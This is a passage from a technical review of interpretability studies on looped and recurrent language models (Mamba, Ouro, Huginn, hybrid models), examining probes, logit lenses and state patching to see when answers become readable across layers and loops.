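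Changing the concepts was less successful than reading them. If the model is asked "What language do they speak there?" about Brazil, and a researcher replaces Brazil with Mexico inside the model, the answer should become Spanish. Wang and Reid found that such edits often made the model output the new concept itself, which here would be "Mexico".

### Readable before the gates respond

Mamba is worse than transformers at finding a particular item in a long text, and researchers usually blame the fixed size of its state. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) removed most of the need for memory by asking the question first. The prompt named a person and then gave a phonebook, and the model had to return that person's number, so in principle it needed to store only one entry. Accuracy still fell as the phonebook grew. Writing the word "target" before the right entry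 more than doubled the accuracy of an 8-billion-weight Mamba-2 model on long phonebooks.

To see whether the entry had reached the state, Yarden and colleagues replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained a linear probe on each layer's flattened state, with 12,000 training prompts and 3,000 test prompts. Each probe had about 21 million weights, but memorising the training prompts would not have helped it on new ones because the professions were random in every prompt. With the flag, the target's profession was easier to read and became readable in much earlier layers.

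The flag may also have helped the probe. It puts the same word near every target, and consistent marking makes a value easier for a linear probe to read. The main evidence that the flag changed what the model stored therefore comes from experiments with Mamba's gates. In the Mamba-2 update, a single gate Δ sets both the share of the old state that survives, α = exp(ΔA), and the weight of the new token, γ = Δ. With A = −1, a gate value of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state and gives the new token little weight, while a value of 3 keeps 5% and gives it much more. Yarden and colleagues copied the gate values at the ten digits of the target's number from the flagged prompt into the unflagged one. This alone raised accuracy almost to the flagged level, and the reverse swap lowered it to the unflagged level.

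Yarden and colleagues then used linear probes to show why the gates went wrong without the flag. At the last digit of each entry, they tested whether a probe could tell the target from the other entries. With the flag, a probe on the residual stream could do this within one or two layers. Without it, AUROC kept rising for nearly ten layers. The gates lagged further behind, with their AUROC rising over roughly ten layers after the signal first appeared in the residual stream. Correcting the gates helped most in the early and middle layers. In some of these, a probe on the residual stream could already pick out the target perfectly, but the gates, which control what the model stores, did not yet reflect the difference.

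### Transplanting states in hybrid models

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) found that in hybrid models, which mix recurrent and attention layers, the recurrent layers determine what information the model retrieves, so the attention layers do not handle retrieval alone.

Zeng and colleagues studied Qwen3.5-9B, in which blocks of three Gated DeltaNet layers alternate with single attention layers. Each prompt listed eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one key. When they cut the network off after different layers, retrieval first appeared when they kept attention layer 19. To find out what determined which pair this layer looked up, they took two prompts with the same list but different questions. They ran both up to the second-to-last token, copied the recurrent states of layers 16 to 18 from the first prompt into the second, and continued the second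 run with its own last token.

In 99% of cases, the model then answered the first prompt's question. Copying the states of the first block or of the block just before layers 16 to 18 never had this effect. Replacing the input to layers 16 to 18 at the last token without changing their states didn't have this effect either. The states of these three layers therefore carried the identity of the requested key, and the attention layer used it to find the value.

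Removing the output of the same three layers, however, left accuracy on the main version of the task at 100%, even though layer 19's attention to the right pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06. Later attention layers made up for the loss by using a weaker signal from other recurrent layers. In Granite-4.0-1B, a smaller hybrid built with Mamba-2 layers, removing the block before the main attention layer reduced accuracy to zero.

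In larger models the job was spread across more blocks. No single block could redirect the answer in Qwen3.5-27B, but transplanting the outputs of five blocks together redirected it 98% of the time. Accuracy stayed at 100% even when all five were removed.

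## Looped language models: when each loop's answer becomes readable

Ouro's training applies the output head after every loop, so a researcher can stop the model after any loop and take its answer, which gives four answers to the same question over four loops. The researcher can then use probes to test how early each answer becomes readable, and whether the states of one loop already reveal the answer of the next.

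### Four answers to one question

Zhu and colleagues ran Ouro-1.4B on Quora Question Pairs, a dataset of short question pairs labeled by whether the two questions mean the same thing. Many pairs are borderline, so the model's answer can change between loops. One pair, labeled equivalent, asks how to prepare for the Union Public Service Commission and how to prepare for civil service.

Zhu and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict the model's own answer after loop i, for i = 2, 3 and 4. The probes used the states from layer 1 to layer 24i, where loop i ends. For loop 3's answer, these are the first 72 of the 96 layer evaluations. AUROC rose quickly within a loop and fell part of the way back at the start of the next one. At layer 24(i − 1), the last layer before loop i, the probes could not reliably predict loop i's answer.

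The high scores at the end of loop i follow from the design of the model. The output head answers "yes" when

(u_yes − u_no) · N(h) > 0

where u_yes and u_no are the head's weights for the two words and N is the final normalisation. Apart from N, this is a linear boundary of the kind a probe fits. The informative part of the curve is how far before the end of the loop the score rises.

For comparison, Zhu and colleagues probed Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an untied transformer that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A linear probe applied before the written reasoning predicted the eventual answer with an AUROC of 0.99. They concluded that the reasoning hardly affected the answer and mostly justified a choice the model had already made. They argue that each loop in Ouro revises a provisional answer, so the sequence of hidden states faithfully records how the model reaches its final answer.

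Zhu and colleagues also counted how often the loops gave the same answer to 1,000 pairs. Loops 2 and 3 agreed on 551 pairs, and loops 2 and 4 on 361. Because there were only two possible answers, loops 3 and 4 could have agreed on at most 810. When they ran the model for more than the four loops used in training, successive loops agreed on nearly every pair.

### Does a revised answer show faithful reasoning?

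Zhu and colleagues call a process faithful if its steps are correct and if changing an intermediate state would change the answer. They treated unpredictable answers and disagreement between loops as signs that the intermediate states matter, but they did not test this by changing any states.

Although the probe failed to predict the answer after loop 3 reliably, the states of all tokens at the end of loop 2 completely determine that answer, because Ouro is a carry loop. The failure shows only that no weighted sum of the probed state gave the answer reliably at that point.

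Wang and Reid found a possible reason for the drop between loops. They gave Ouro-2.6B a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", without naming Italy. Their derivative-based linear maps carried the concept "Italy" from the middle layers of a loop to the end of that loop. Maps from the middle of loop 2 to the middle of loop 3 lost the concept, although both states contained it. Wang and Reid conclude that each loop ends by converting its results into the format of next-token predictions, and that the next loop converts them back nonlinearly.

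The logit lens shows the same conversion. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Ouro-1.4B on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. In the later loops, accuracy fell over the early layers and recovered towards the end. Zhu and colleagues fitted their probes to particular layers, which corrects for a linear change of format but not a nonlinear one. A partial reset in AUROC could therefore come from the conversion even if the model never re-evaluated its answer.

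The comparison with Qwen is also uneven, because Qwen's probe used the output scores at the last token, after every layer had processed the question, while Ouro's probes at the loop boundaries read states partway through processing. A middle layer of Qwen would be a closer match. If a model can judge two short questions correctly without writing anything, its written reasoning will usually reach the same judgment, so an AUROC of 0.99 on such questions is weak evidence that the reasoning would make no difference on harder ones.

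Disagreement between loops is even weaker evidence of faithfulness. A model that gave an arbitrary answer after each loop would also give different answers between loops, and the probes would fail on it too. Showing that the intermediate states produce the answer requires changing them, for example by patching.

### What 36% agreement can mean

Two people who answered by flipping coins would agree half the time, so 361 agreements in 1,000 is surprisingly few. The explanation may lie in how often each loop says "yes". If loop 2 says "yes" to a share p of the pairs and loop 4 to a share q, and their answers are otherwise unrelated, they agree on a share

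pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

With p = 0.85 and q = 0.30, this is 0.255 + 0.105 = 0.36, almost exactly the observed figure. The same figure would mean something else at other rates:

| "Yes" on loop 2 | "Yes" on loop 4 | Agreement if unrelated | What an observed 36% would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Loop 4 tends to reverse loop 2's answers |
| 85% | 30% | 36% | The two loops' answers are unrelated |
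| 90% | 26% | 31% | The loops agree as often as these rates allow |

In the last row, loop 4 might just require more similarity for a "yes" answer. A stricter threshold would leave the pairs in the same order. AUROC depends only on that order, so a probe on the earlier loop should still predict the later answer well. The poor scores at the loop boundaries therefore count against this explanation, but not against the other two.

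Zhu and colleagues report the agreement but not the "yes" rates. Counting the four combinations of yes-or-no answers for each pair of loops would show which explanation is right. Accuracy on the dataset's own labels would also help. When two yes-or-no answers differ, exactly one is right, so loops that agree on only 36.1% of pairs cannot average more than 68% accuracy. If loop 4 was right 90% of the time, loop 2 was right at most 46%, which is worse than guessing.

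The low agreement is unusual for this model. On ARC-Easy, Ouro-1.4B scored 80.3% after loop 2 and 84.0% after loop 4, so both loops must have given the same correct answer on at least 64% of the questions. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, measured agreement directly on 128 four-option questions from each of two tests. On average, the answers after loops 1 to 3 matched the answer after loop 4 on 69% of questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 73% from ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions. Unrelated guesses would match on about 25%.

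Luo and Yu also compared the correctness of Huginn's answers after loops 4 and 32 on the 128 MMLU questions. Of the 61 answers that changed, 24 went from wrong to right, 7 from right to wrong, and 30 from one wrong answer to another, so accuracy rose by 13 percentage points. Only 20 answers changed between loops 16 and 32, with 4 going from wrong to right and 6 from right to wrong.

How often an answer changes also depends on how the researcher obtains it. On 32 ARC-Challenge questions, Luo and Yu had Huginn choose the letter of an option, and its answers after loops 8, 16 and 24 differed from its final answer 34% of the time. When they instead compared the probabilities of the options' full texts, without listing the options in the prompt, the answers differed 6% of the time. The two methods gave the same final answer on only 10 of the 32 questions, so the loop at which an answer becomes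 fixed depends partly on the question format.

### Ranking finished answers

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* used probes to find out when the best of several finished answers can be identified from a model's states. The model reads each answer instead of producing one. The study used Ouro-RLTT, a version of Ouro-2.6B with extra reinforcement learning, and 8,592 candidate answers on alignment, reasoning, maths, coding and logic. It averaged the states over each text and fitted a ranking probe at layers 8, 16 and 24 on every loop. The score is how often the probe's top choice was one of the best answers in its group, and random choice would score 0.28.

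The three layers scored 0.40 to 0.43 on loop 1 and 0.56 to 0.58 on loop 2. On loop 3, layers 8 and 16 reached 0.63 and 0.61, about as good as the last layers on loop 4, which scored 0.64 and 0.61. Choosing the longest answer scored 0.26, so length does not explain the result.

The loop 1 scores are weaker than they look because probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.33 to 0.42, well above the expected 0.28. The study did not identify the cause. Each of these control probes was trained only once, so its score is also uncertain. At layer 8, the real probe scored only 0.06 above its control on loop 1, compared with 0.19 on loop 4.

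The study concludes that most of the gain comes with the second loop, but the improvement may have come in the second half of loop 1, which the study did not probe. The last layer probed on loop 1 was layer 24, halfway through the block, and the next was layer 8 on loop 2. These are the 24th and 56th of 192 layer evaluations. Probing layers 36 and 47 on loop 1 would show whether the improvement came earlier, but the study probed them only on loop 4.

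An untied transformer can evidently make answer quality readable in a single pass through its layers, which gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. The study fitted similar probes to layers 24 and 36 of MiniCPM-2B, which has 40 layers and runs each of them once. On a larger test of 3,525 groups of answers, the probes chose a best answer 54% of the time, compared with 63% for Ouro-RLTT. The study gives no chance rate for this test, and the two models differ in training data and width, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of looping.

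The same rise appeared in three other versions of Ouro, where early layers scored 0.40 to 0.47 on loop 1 and 0.59 to 0.64 by loops 3 and 4. In Ouro-1.4B, the early layers overtook the late ones, with layer 12 scoring 0.62 on loop 3 and layers 18 and 23 scoring 0.56 and 0.55 on loop 4. In Huginn, the score rose more slowly, from 0.33 on loop 1 to 0.44 on loop 8. Huginn's training used 32 loops on average, so these scores cover only the start of its computation.

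### Moving a ranking probe between loops

These probes transferred well from loop 4 to loop 1 but poorly from loop 1 to loop 4. Probes from loops 2 and 3 worked on loop 4 with almost no loss. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 to 0.99 with those of loop 4's own probes, compared with 0.53 to 0.78 for probes from loop 1.

Loop 1's probes may rely partly on features that help on loop 1 and disappear later, a possibility raised in the study. A faint signal on loop 1, which would make these probes poor estimates of a shared direction, is probably not the whole explanation. If the direction were the same and only the estimates differed, loop 4's probe, as the better estimate, should beat loop 1's own probe on loop 1. It only matched that probe at layers 16 and 24, and it scored 0.045 lower at layer 8.

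It also mentions changes in the spread of the states. Suppose one coordinate has nothing to do with answer quality and varies ten times as much on loop 4 as on loop 1. A probe trained on loop 1 could give this coordinate a small accidental weight without much harm, but the same weight would add ten times as much noise on loop 4. A probe trained on loop 4 would have learned to ignore the coordinate, and could ignore it on loop 1 too. This would produce the same lopsided result even if both loops stored quality in the same way. The probes were also trained for only 60 optimisation steps, which could have had a similar effect.

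More training data would help distinguish these explanations. If loop 1's probes transfer badly because they are poor estimates, training them on more answers should help. If the cause is a change in spread, standardising each loop's states should help instead. If the probes rely on features peculiar to loop 1, neither change should fix the poor transfer.

In Huginn, a probe trained on loop 1 scored 0.093 lower on loop 8, where the signal was stronger, than a probe trained on loop 8. Probes from loop 1 worked on loops 2 to 4 with no measurable loss, which made Huginn seem different at first, but scores on those loops were only 0.30 to 0.36, so they had little room to fall.

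### Looking for steps in Huginn

Since Huginn runs its four-layer block many times, it might work through a calculation one step per loop. Lu and colleagues used lenses to look for such steps. To work out 2 × 3 + 1, a model can first find the intermediate result, 6, and then the answer, 7. If Huginn did this over successive loops, "6" should rise in the lens's ranking of tokens before "7" does.

Huginn got only 19% of such questions right when it answered without writing any steps. Lu and colleagues therefore selected 67 questions that it answered correctly and whose intermediate result and final answer were different single digits. They ran the model for 16 loops and plotted the average rank of each digit. Both digits rose quickly in rank over the first few loops, with the final answer generally ahead. Around loop 6, the two digits switched order in most examples, which they could not explain.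 They found little evidence of a hidden chain of thought.

Their baseline makes even the rise of the intermediate result hard to interpret. They compared the two digits with the word "the". Once the state indicates that a digit comes next, all ten digits are likely to outrank "the", whether or not the model has calculated anything. A digit not involved in the question would be a better comparison.

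Whether an answer is readable depends on the layer as much as the loop. Lu and colleagues plotted the rank of the predicted token at every layer and found that it oscillated with a period of four layers. States from the fourth layer of the block gave sensible numbers only when decoded through the model's last two layers. States from the block's first two layers gave many numbers through the logit lens but virtually none through the model's last two layers. Anyone who fixed one layer and one lens in advance could have found an answer on the first few loops or no answer at all, depending on the choice.

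Huginn's test results also show little sign of step-by-step calculation. Without written steps, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 3.1% with 4 loops to 4.9% with 32, and more loops, up to 256, did not improve it further. With written steps, it reached 24.9% under the strictest scoring.

Simple facts are easier to find. Given "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", Wang and Reid's lens ranked "Tokyo" first by the second or third loop, and the answer stayed readable through all 16. To test whether the state was storing such answers, they cut off Huginn's supply of the prompt from loop 8 onward, which was possible because Huginn is a re-read loop. Over eight prompts, the median rank of the answer worsened from 11 to 2,749 within one loop and soon reached chance level. Huginn therefore seems to rebuild the answer on every loop instead of keeping it in memory.

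In Ouro, answers appeared on later loops for harder prompts. "Paris" ranked first at the end of loop 1 for a question about the Eiffel Tower, and "Italy" appeared on loop 2 for the boot riddle. For 47 + 38, the lens gave "eighty" at the end of loop 2, but the full answer didn't settle in the middle layers until loop 4. These are single prompts chosen as illustrations.

### States that stop changing

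An answer can stay readable from loop to loop because the state itself has stopped changing. A state h* is a fixed point of the shared block F if F(h*) = h*, so that another loop returns the same state. Blayney and colleagues point out that each layer inside the block then has a fixed point of its own. Take a block of two layers, B₁ followed by B₂, and write g for the state after the first layer:

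g = B₁(h*), and B₂(g) = h*

On the next loop, the first layer receives h* again and returns g again. The model therefore moves around the same closed path on every loop, and g and h* can be far apart on that path.

Blayney and colleagues compared each layer's state across loops with its state after 128 loops. The states converged quickly in Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted into a looped transformer, but kept drifting in Ouro-1.4B.

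The re-read design helps to explain the difference. Suppose the state is a single number and the prompt supplies e = 1 on each loop:

hᵣ₊₁ = 0.5 hᵣ + e

From a start of 10, the state goes to 6, 4, 3 and 2.5 and approaches 2. It would approach 2 from any start, because each loop multiplies the remaining distance by 0.5. In a real model, a matrix replaces the 0.5, and its spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue) must be below 1 for the state to settle. Blayney and colleagues measured spectral radii of 0.45 to 0.52 in three trained models converted from ordinary transformers, including Rec-OLMo. This analysis leaves out the nonlinear part of the update, and it doesn't apply to Ouro or Huginn, which normalise the state. But in experiments with untrained models, every design became unstable without the repeated prompt.

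Once a layer has converged to its fixed point, a probe on it gives the same output on every later loop. Blayney and colleagues trained linear probes to answer ARC-Easy questions from Huginn's states, and accuracy rose for about ten loops before levelling off.

A looped model's answer can stay the same while its state keeps changing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Ouro's answers converge to a fixed point after loop 4, since successive loops then almost always agree, but the state of Ouro-1.4B continues to drift. A yes-or-no answer depends only on which side of a boundary the state lies, and the state can move a long way without crossing it. Small changes between loops may still add up. Ouro-1.4B's accuracy on MMLU falls from 67.5% after loop 4 to 64.5% after loop 8.

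### When eight models settle on a token

Olszowiec and colleagues compared the eight released models without training any probes, by applying each model's own output layers after every loop. They called a token decided on the first loop after which the top prediction never changes again. They called a state settled if its last steps were less than a quarter as large as its first ones. The table leaves out the two reasoning versions of Ouro:

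| Model | States that settle | Answer tokens decided on loop 1 | Best loop for predicting the prompt's next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 10–19% | 76–89% | 3 or 4 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 93–96% | 76–89% | 4 |
| LoopUS-1.7B | 98–100% | 33% | Little change after loop 2 |
| Parcae-1.3B and Rec-OLMo | 98–100% | 76–89% | Little change after the first few |
| Huginn-3.5B | 98–100% | 33% | Most of the gain by loop 8 to 10 |

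The range of 76–89% covers all the Ouro models, Parcae and Rec-OLMo. In LoopUS, 96% of answer tokens were decided by loop 2, while Huginn took 8 to 11 of its 16 loops to reach 90%. Huginn's top prediction changed 1.4 to 1.7 times per token, more than in any other model, even though nearly all its states settled.

The models can decide most tokens early and still often revise their answers on the Quora pairs. Olszowiec and colleagues counted every token in the models' written answers, and many of these follow almost automatically from the words before them. The Quora test covers only the single token that determines the answer, on questions chosen because they are ambiguous.

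The predicted probabilities also keep changing after the top token is fixed. In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 73% to 88% of the total change came after that point, mostly in favour of the top token. Readable bits can therefore keep rising for several loops while accuracy stays flat, and the two measures would give different onsets for the same answer.

More loops did not always improve the predictions. For 3% to 11% of prompt tokens, an earlier loop predicted the next token correctly and the last loop did not. A majority vote over the loops never beat the best single loop. On most datasets, the reasoning versions of Ouro predicted the prompt's next token best on loop 1 or 2 and got worse after that. But in Zhu and colleagues' tests, the larger reasoning version solved 19% of OlympiadBench's competition-level science and maths problems with one loop and 76% with four. The loop that best predicts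 the next token of a given text can therefore differ from the loop on which a model solves problems best.

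## Looped models trained on tasks with known intermediate steps

Nobody knows for certain which intermediate values a pretrained model computes when it answers a riddle or a word problem, or in what order. If a probe finds nothing, it may have been trained to predict a value the model never computes. Researchers avoid this problem by training small looped transformers on artificial tasks in which the prompt or the training data determines every intermediate value. They can then train a probe for each step and see where in the loops that step's value becomes decodable.

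A model may not follow the known intermediate steps even when it answers correctly. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow chains of up to 40 memorised facts and found that they still answered well on chains of 80. Using patching, they then found that only the last few relations in a chain had much effect on the answer. In such a dataset, paths from different starting points can merge, so the last few relations nearly determine the answer. Kohli and colleagues therefore built a new dataset in which each relation is a permutation, a one-to-one mapping of the entities onto the same set of entities, so two paths that start at different entities and follow the same relations never meet.

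### Walking around a ring

The ring task of Sesodia and colleagues has the same property, because each node has exactly one predecessor. The model must follow the shuffled links of a 16-node ring for 1 to 15 steps. From node 3, for example, four steps might lead through 11, 6 and 2 to 9. For this question, the model is trained to output only 9, not the intermediate nodes.

The main looped model ran a block of four layers eight times and had 3.2 million weights. The untied model had 32 layers and 25.7 million weights, so each model performed 32 layer evaluations. The probes read the state at the token just before the answer, with a separate probe for every layer and every node on the walk. A node's onset is again the first layer where selectivity reaches 0.5. On an untrained looped model, every probe stayed within 0.008 of chance.

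For four-step walks, the onsets in individual training runs were:

| Model | Learning rate | First node | Second node | Third node | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, run 1 | 0.0003 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Looped, run 2 | 0.0003 | 8 | 13 | 20 | 24 |
| Looped, run 3 | 0.0003 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
| Untied, run 1 | 0.0003 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, run 2 | 0.0003 | 17 | 25 | 29 | 30 |
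| Untied, run 3 | 0.0003 | 25 | 28 | 32 | 31 |
| Untied with extra supervision, run 1 | 0.001 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 28 |
| Untied with extra supervision, run 2 | 0.001 | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

In the looped model, the nodes became readable in order, a few layers apart. Sesodia and colleagues call this pattern a staircase. In the untied model, with one exception, no node past the start was readable before layer 25, and then they all became readable within a few layers. In one run, the answer became readable a layer before the node that leads to it.

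The probes read only one token, so they can't show what the untied model did in its first 24 layers. The model could have been processing the links at other tokens, for example by working out where two steps lead from each node, which would leave fewer steps to take at the end. Probing the tokens that list the links would test this.

### What the untied model needed

Sesodia and colleagues counted a run as successful if its accuracy reached 80% for every number of steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, the looped model succeeded in all five runs and the untied model in none. At 0.0003, the looped model succeeded in all five and the untied model in four. At 0.0001, each succeeded in one run. Looping therefore widened the range of learning rates that worked. Testing only at 0.001 would have made the untied model look unable to learn the task.

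Extra supervision also helped the untied model. When training applied the output head after layers 8, 16 and 24 as well as at the end, the model succeeded in two of five runs at the higher learning rate. Those two runs, shown in the last two rows of the table, also have a staircase, although a less regular one. An untied transformer can therefore spread a walk over its layers with this extra supervision.

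Models needed depth to solve the task, but depth alone was not enough. At the higher learning rate, no model with eight or fewer layer evaluations solved it, and neither did a 16-layer block that looped only twice. On a ring of 32 nodes, where going backwards is never a shortcut, the looped model learned walks of up to six steps in one run, one step in another, and none in a third. The untied model never learned walks longer than one step.

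The two designs differed in more than weight sharing. The looped model also received a learned vector marking each loop, and part of its block started at zero. Three of four runs succeeded without the loop vector, so it was not essential.

*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the advantage of looping depends on whether the models compared have the same width or the same number of weights. Its models read a list of rearrangements of four objects and output their combined effect at every position. On lists longer than those in training, the looped model's accuracy was 21%, compared with 26% for an untied model of the same width and 15% for a narrower untied model with the same number of weights.

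### How many steps fit in one loop

A looped transformer could complete exactly one step of a task per loop. To test this, Sesodia and colleagues divided 32 layer evaluations in three different ways and probed the resulting models on eight-step walks. The table shows the usual result for each model.

| Layers in the block | Loops | Loop by which the answer was readable | Layer evaluations by then |
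|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 24 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 32 |

The model with 16 loops took about one step per loop in two of three runs and left its last loops unused. The model with eight loops took about two loops to complete the first step and later caught up by completing two steps in one loop. The model with four loops completed several steps in each. Sesodia and colleagues conclude that looped models adjust the number of steps they complete per loop to the number of loops available.

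The experiment alone can't establish this, because the models with fewer loops also had larger blocks. In all three models, a step took roughly three or four layer evaluations, so the number of steps completed per loop could simply reflect how many layers a step requires.

Zhang and colleagues separated the two explanations by keeping the same two-layer block and changing only the number of loops in training. The model solved 0.51 positions per loop with twice as many loops as items in the list, 1.00 with equal numbers, 2.00 with half as many loops, and 4.00 with a quarter as many. The block could evidently handle four positions per loop, but it handled only one when trained with as many loops as items. On a simpler task, tracking whether a running count is odd or even, the model never solved fewer than one position per loop, however many loops it had.

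The pace can also vary within a single model. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained a two-layer block to follow eight links in eight loops, then applied the output head after each loop. The prediction moved mainly one node per loop on some walks and mainly two on others. Averaging over many walks would combine these into one smooth curve, so a shallow slope in a probe plot doesn't show that each walk advanced slowly.

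### Swapping one walk for another

Sesodia and colleagues tested whether the model uses the states in its staircase by running it with eight loops on two six-step prompts that had the same ring but different starting nodes. After a chosen loop, they replaced the first run's states at the token before the answer and at the answer's first digit with those from the second run, then ran the remaining loops.

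When the patch came after loop 2 or later, two of the five trained models always gave the second prompt's answer, and a third did so at least 97% of the time. The fourth reached 100% only when the patch came after loop 6. The fifth gave that answer 46% to 70% of the time, and it got only 76% of these questions right without a patch. An untrained model gave neither prompt's answer.

The copied states therefore control the answer. But they contain everything stored at those tokens, perhaps including the starting node, so the result does not show that the model used the node a probe could read there.

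Sesodia and colleagues also tried a stricter test, with the same starting node but different rings. Suppose the second walk has reached node 6 after three steps. If the copied state records only "now at 6", the model should take the remaining three steps from 6 along the first prompt's ring. One model gave the resulting node at most 19% of the time, and the other four at most 6%. Guessing would give about 6%. The copied state may have carried details of the second ring that conflicted with the links in the first prompt, or it may never have worked as a simple pointer to a node.

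### Looking up a memorised fact

Massoli and colleagues found that even recalling someone's birth city, which takes one lookup rather than the many steps of following a ring, can take several loops to become readable. They trained looped transformers with an 11-layer block on invented biographies of 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and the training loss applied only to the last loop. They scored their tuned lenses on memorised people they had not used to fit the lenses.

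| Biographies | Loops | Readable bits after loop 1 | Loop reaching 95% of the final score | Share of all loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 4 | 5.67 | 1.99 | 0.50 |
| 50,000 | 4 | 1.21 | 2.98 | 0.74 |
| 100,000 | 4 | −0.11 | 3.77 | 0.94 |
| 20,000 | 8 | 2.32 | 3.86 | 0.48 |
| 50,000 | 8 | −0.09 | 5.53 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 8 | −0.56 | 6.73 | 0.84 |

All six versions ended with 8.93 readable bits, so a test of the final answers would have found no difference. (The paper prints the shares as percentages, such as 0.50% and 0.74%, but its loop counts show that they are fractions.) With twice as many loops available, the lookup took nearly twice as many, much as extra loops slowed the pace in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

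The lens might have caused some of this pattern by rearranging the states itself. Massoli and colleagues tested this by restricting its matrix to

W = I + U V

where I leaves the state unchanged, V computes a few weighted sums of it, and U adds a vector back for each sum. With 16 sums, the lens had 6,336 adjustable numbers per loop instead of 37,056. It scored up to 2.1 bits lower in some early loops, but the final scores hardly changed and heavier loads still delayed the lookup. The amount readable early on thus depends on the lens, while the effect of load does not.

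Massoli and colleagues also analyzed the states without a trained readout. Using six paraphrases of each biography, they calculated how much of the variation between states came from differences between people and how much from differences between answers, such as different birth cities. After correcting for what random groupings would produce, people accounted for 81% to 83% of the variation after the first loop and 66% to 76% after the last. The share for answers grew over the loops, to about 16% with 20,000 biographies and 5% with 100,000. For people absent from the training data, the share for people was nearly the same, but the share for answers stayed near zero. The state thus identifies the person from the first loop, whether or not the model was trained on facts about them, and the answer develops later.

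### Supervising every loop

The models could have retrieved the facts in fewer loops. Massoli and colleagues retrained eight configurations with a loss after every loop and a separate normalisation for each loop's output. In all eight, the model's own output gave 8.89 or 8.90 readable bits after loop 1, within 0.02 of its final score. The corresponding models trained with a loss on only the last loop took 2.0 to 6.8 loops to reach 95% of their final lens score. With 100,000 biographies, stopping a retrained model after loop 1 reduced accuracy by at most about half a percentage point.

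A single pass through the block is evidently enough to look up these facts, which fits the same work's finding that models that ran the block once memorised as much as those that ran it four or eight times. A late onset can therefore reflect when the model was trained to produce an answer rather than how much computation the answer required. The retraining changed both the loss and the normalisation, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The first reading was also taken at the end of loop 1, after 8 to 20 layers depending on the configuration, so we couldn't detect any delay within that loop.

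Heavier loads delayed the lookup in single-pass models too. When the 11-layer block ran only once, the lens reached half its final score at 65% of the depth for 20,000 biographies, 83% for 50,000 and 92% for 100,000.

Massoli and colleagues also trained untied models with 44 and 88 layers, matching the effective depth of the looped ones. The looped models reached half their final score between 23% and 65% of the way through. Untied models of the same width reached that point at 81% to 88%, and narrower untied models with about as many weights as the looped ones reached it at 93% to 99%. In the untied models of the same width, going from 50,000 to 100,000 biographies caused no further delay, perhaps because they had four to eight times as many weights to store the facts in.

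The ring task shows the same contrast. At the learning rate that suited both designs, the answer to a four-step walk became readable 50% to 75% of the way through the looped model and 94% to 97% of the way through the untied one. In both studies, looping made the information readable earlier when training supervised only the final output. Neither study explains why. The looped model may start computing the answer sooner because the weights that produce it on the last loop also run on every earlier loop, whereas an untied model can compute it entirely in its last layers.

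The effect of earlier supervision depends on the task. It made memorised facts almost completely readable after one loop, because a lookup needs only one pass through the block. On the ring, the untied model's first node appeared at layer 10 or 16 instead of about layer 25, but the answer appeared only at layer 24 or 28 because each step still needed the previous step's result.

### Chains of memorised facts

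Some questions, such as "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*", combine several lookups. Kohli and colleagues studied these with an artificial set of 200 entities and 10 relations, so the models memorised 2,000 facts. The prompt gives a starting entity and a list of relations, and the model has to recall each entity in the chain from its weights. Training scores only the last entity.

Looping is useful here because a fact may be needed at more than one depth. In a separate two-step experiment, Kohli and colleagues trained models on 40,000 facts but never used 5% of them in combinations. On questions that combined those facts, an untied eight-layer model could find the intermediate entity only from about layer 7, and it never reached the correct answer. A four-layer block with two loops eventually learned to answer such questions. It could use the same weights to find the first fact on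 loop 1 and the second on loop 2.

Massoli and colleagues fitted probes to two of the released models for longer chains. One was trained with six loops throughout and learned chains of up to 13 relations. The other was trained with a random number of loops, from two to eight, and learned chains of up to 22 relations. In both models, the intermediate entities became readable in chain order. Earlier entities stayed readable in the six-loop model but became less readable in the other.

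The model with varying loops also reached 80% accuracy on 12-step chains sooner, at loop 5 instead of loop 6. However, it had trained for longer and on longer chains, so varying the loops may not explain the difference. When Massoli and colleagues retrained three models of each kind and compared them after the same 13-step stage, those with varying loops were up to one loop faster on short chains and up to one loop slower on chains of 11 to 13 steps.

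In the ring task, the nodes became readable one after another at the last token of the prompt, whereas here each entity became readable at the token of the relation leading to it. At the position where the model writes its answer, the output head ranked the starting entity or an early intermediate one first in at most 6.7% of chains. Only the second-to-last entity ranked first there more often, in up to 42.5% of six-step chains in one of the models with varying loops. Applying the logit lens only at that position would have missed most of the chain.

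*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) reports both arrangements on the same type of task. In a re-read model whose number of loops matched the length of the input, the final token held the current entity, which changed from loop to loop. In a carry model trained with varying numbers of loops, like those of Kohli and colleagues, the entities appeared at successive relation tokens. The best token to probe can therefore depend on the model as well as the task.

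### Replacing one entity in a chain

Massoli and colleagues then tested whether the six-loop model uses the entities that the probes read. They took ten-step chains and, at the start of each loop, found the last entity in the chain that the probes could identify confidently along with all those before it. At that entity's token, they replaced only the part of the state that distinguishes entities for the probe:

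h′ = h + P(h_donor − h)

The donor state came from a chain with a different starting entity but the same remaining relations. P keeps the difference between the donor and original states only in the 199 directions, out of 768, that the entity probe uses, so the rest of the original state did not change.
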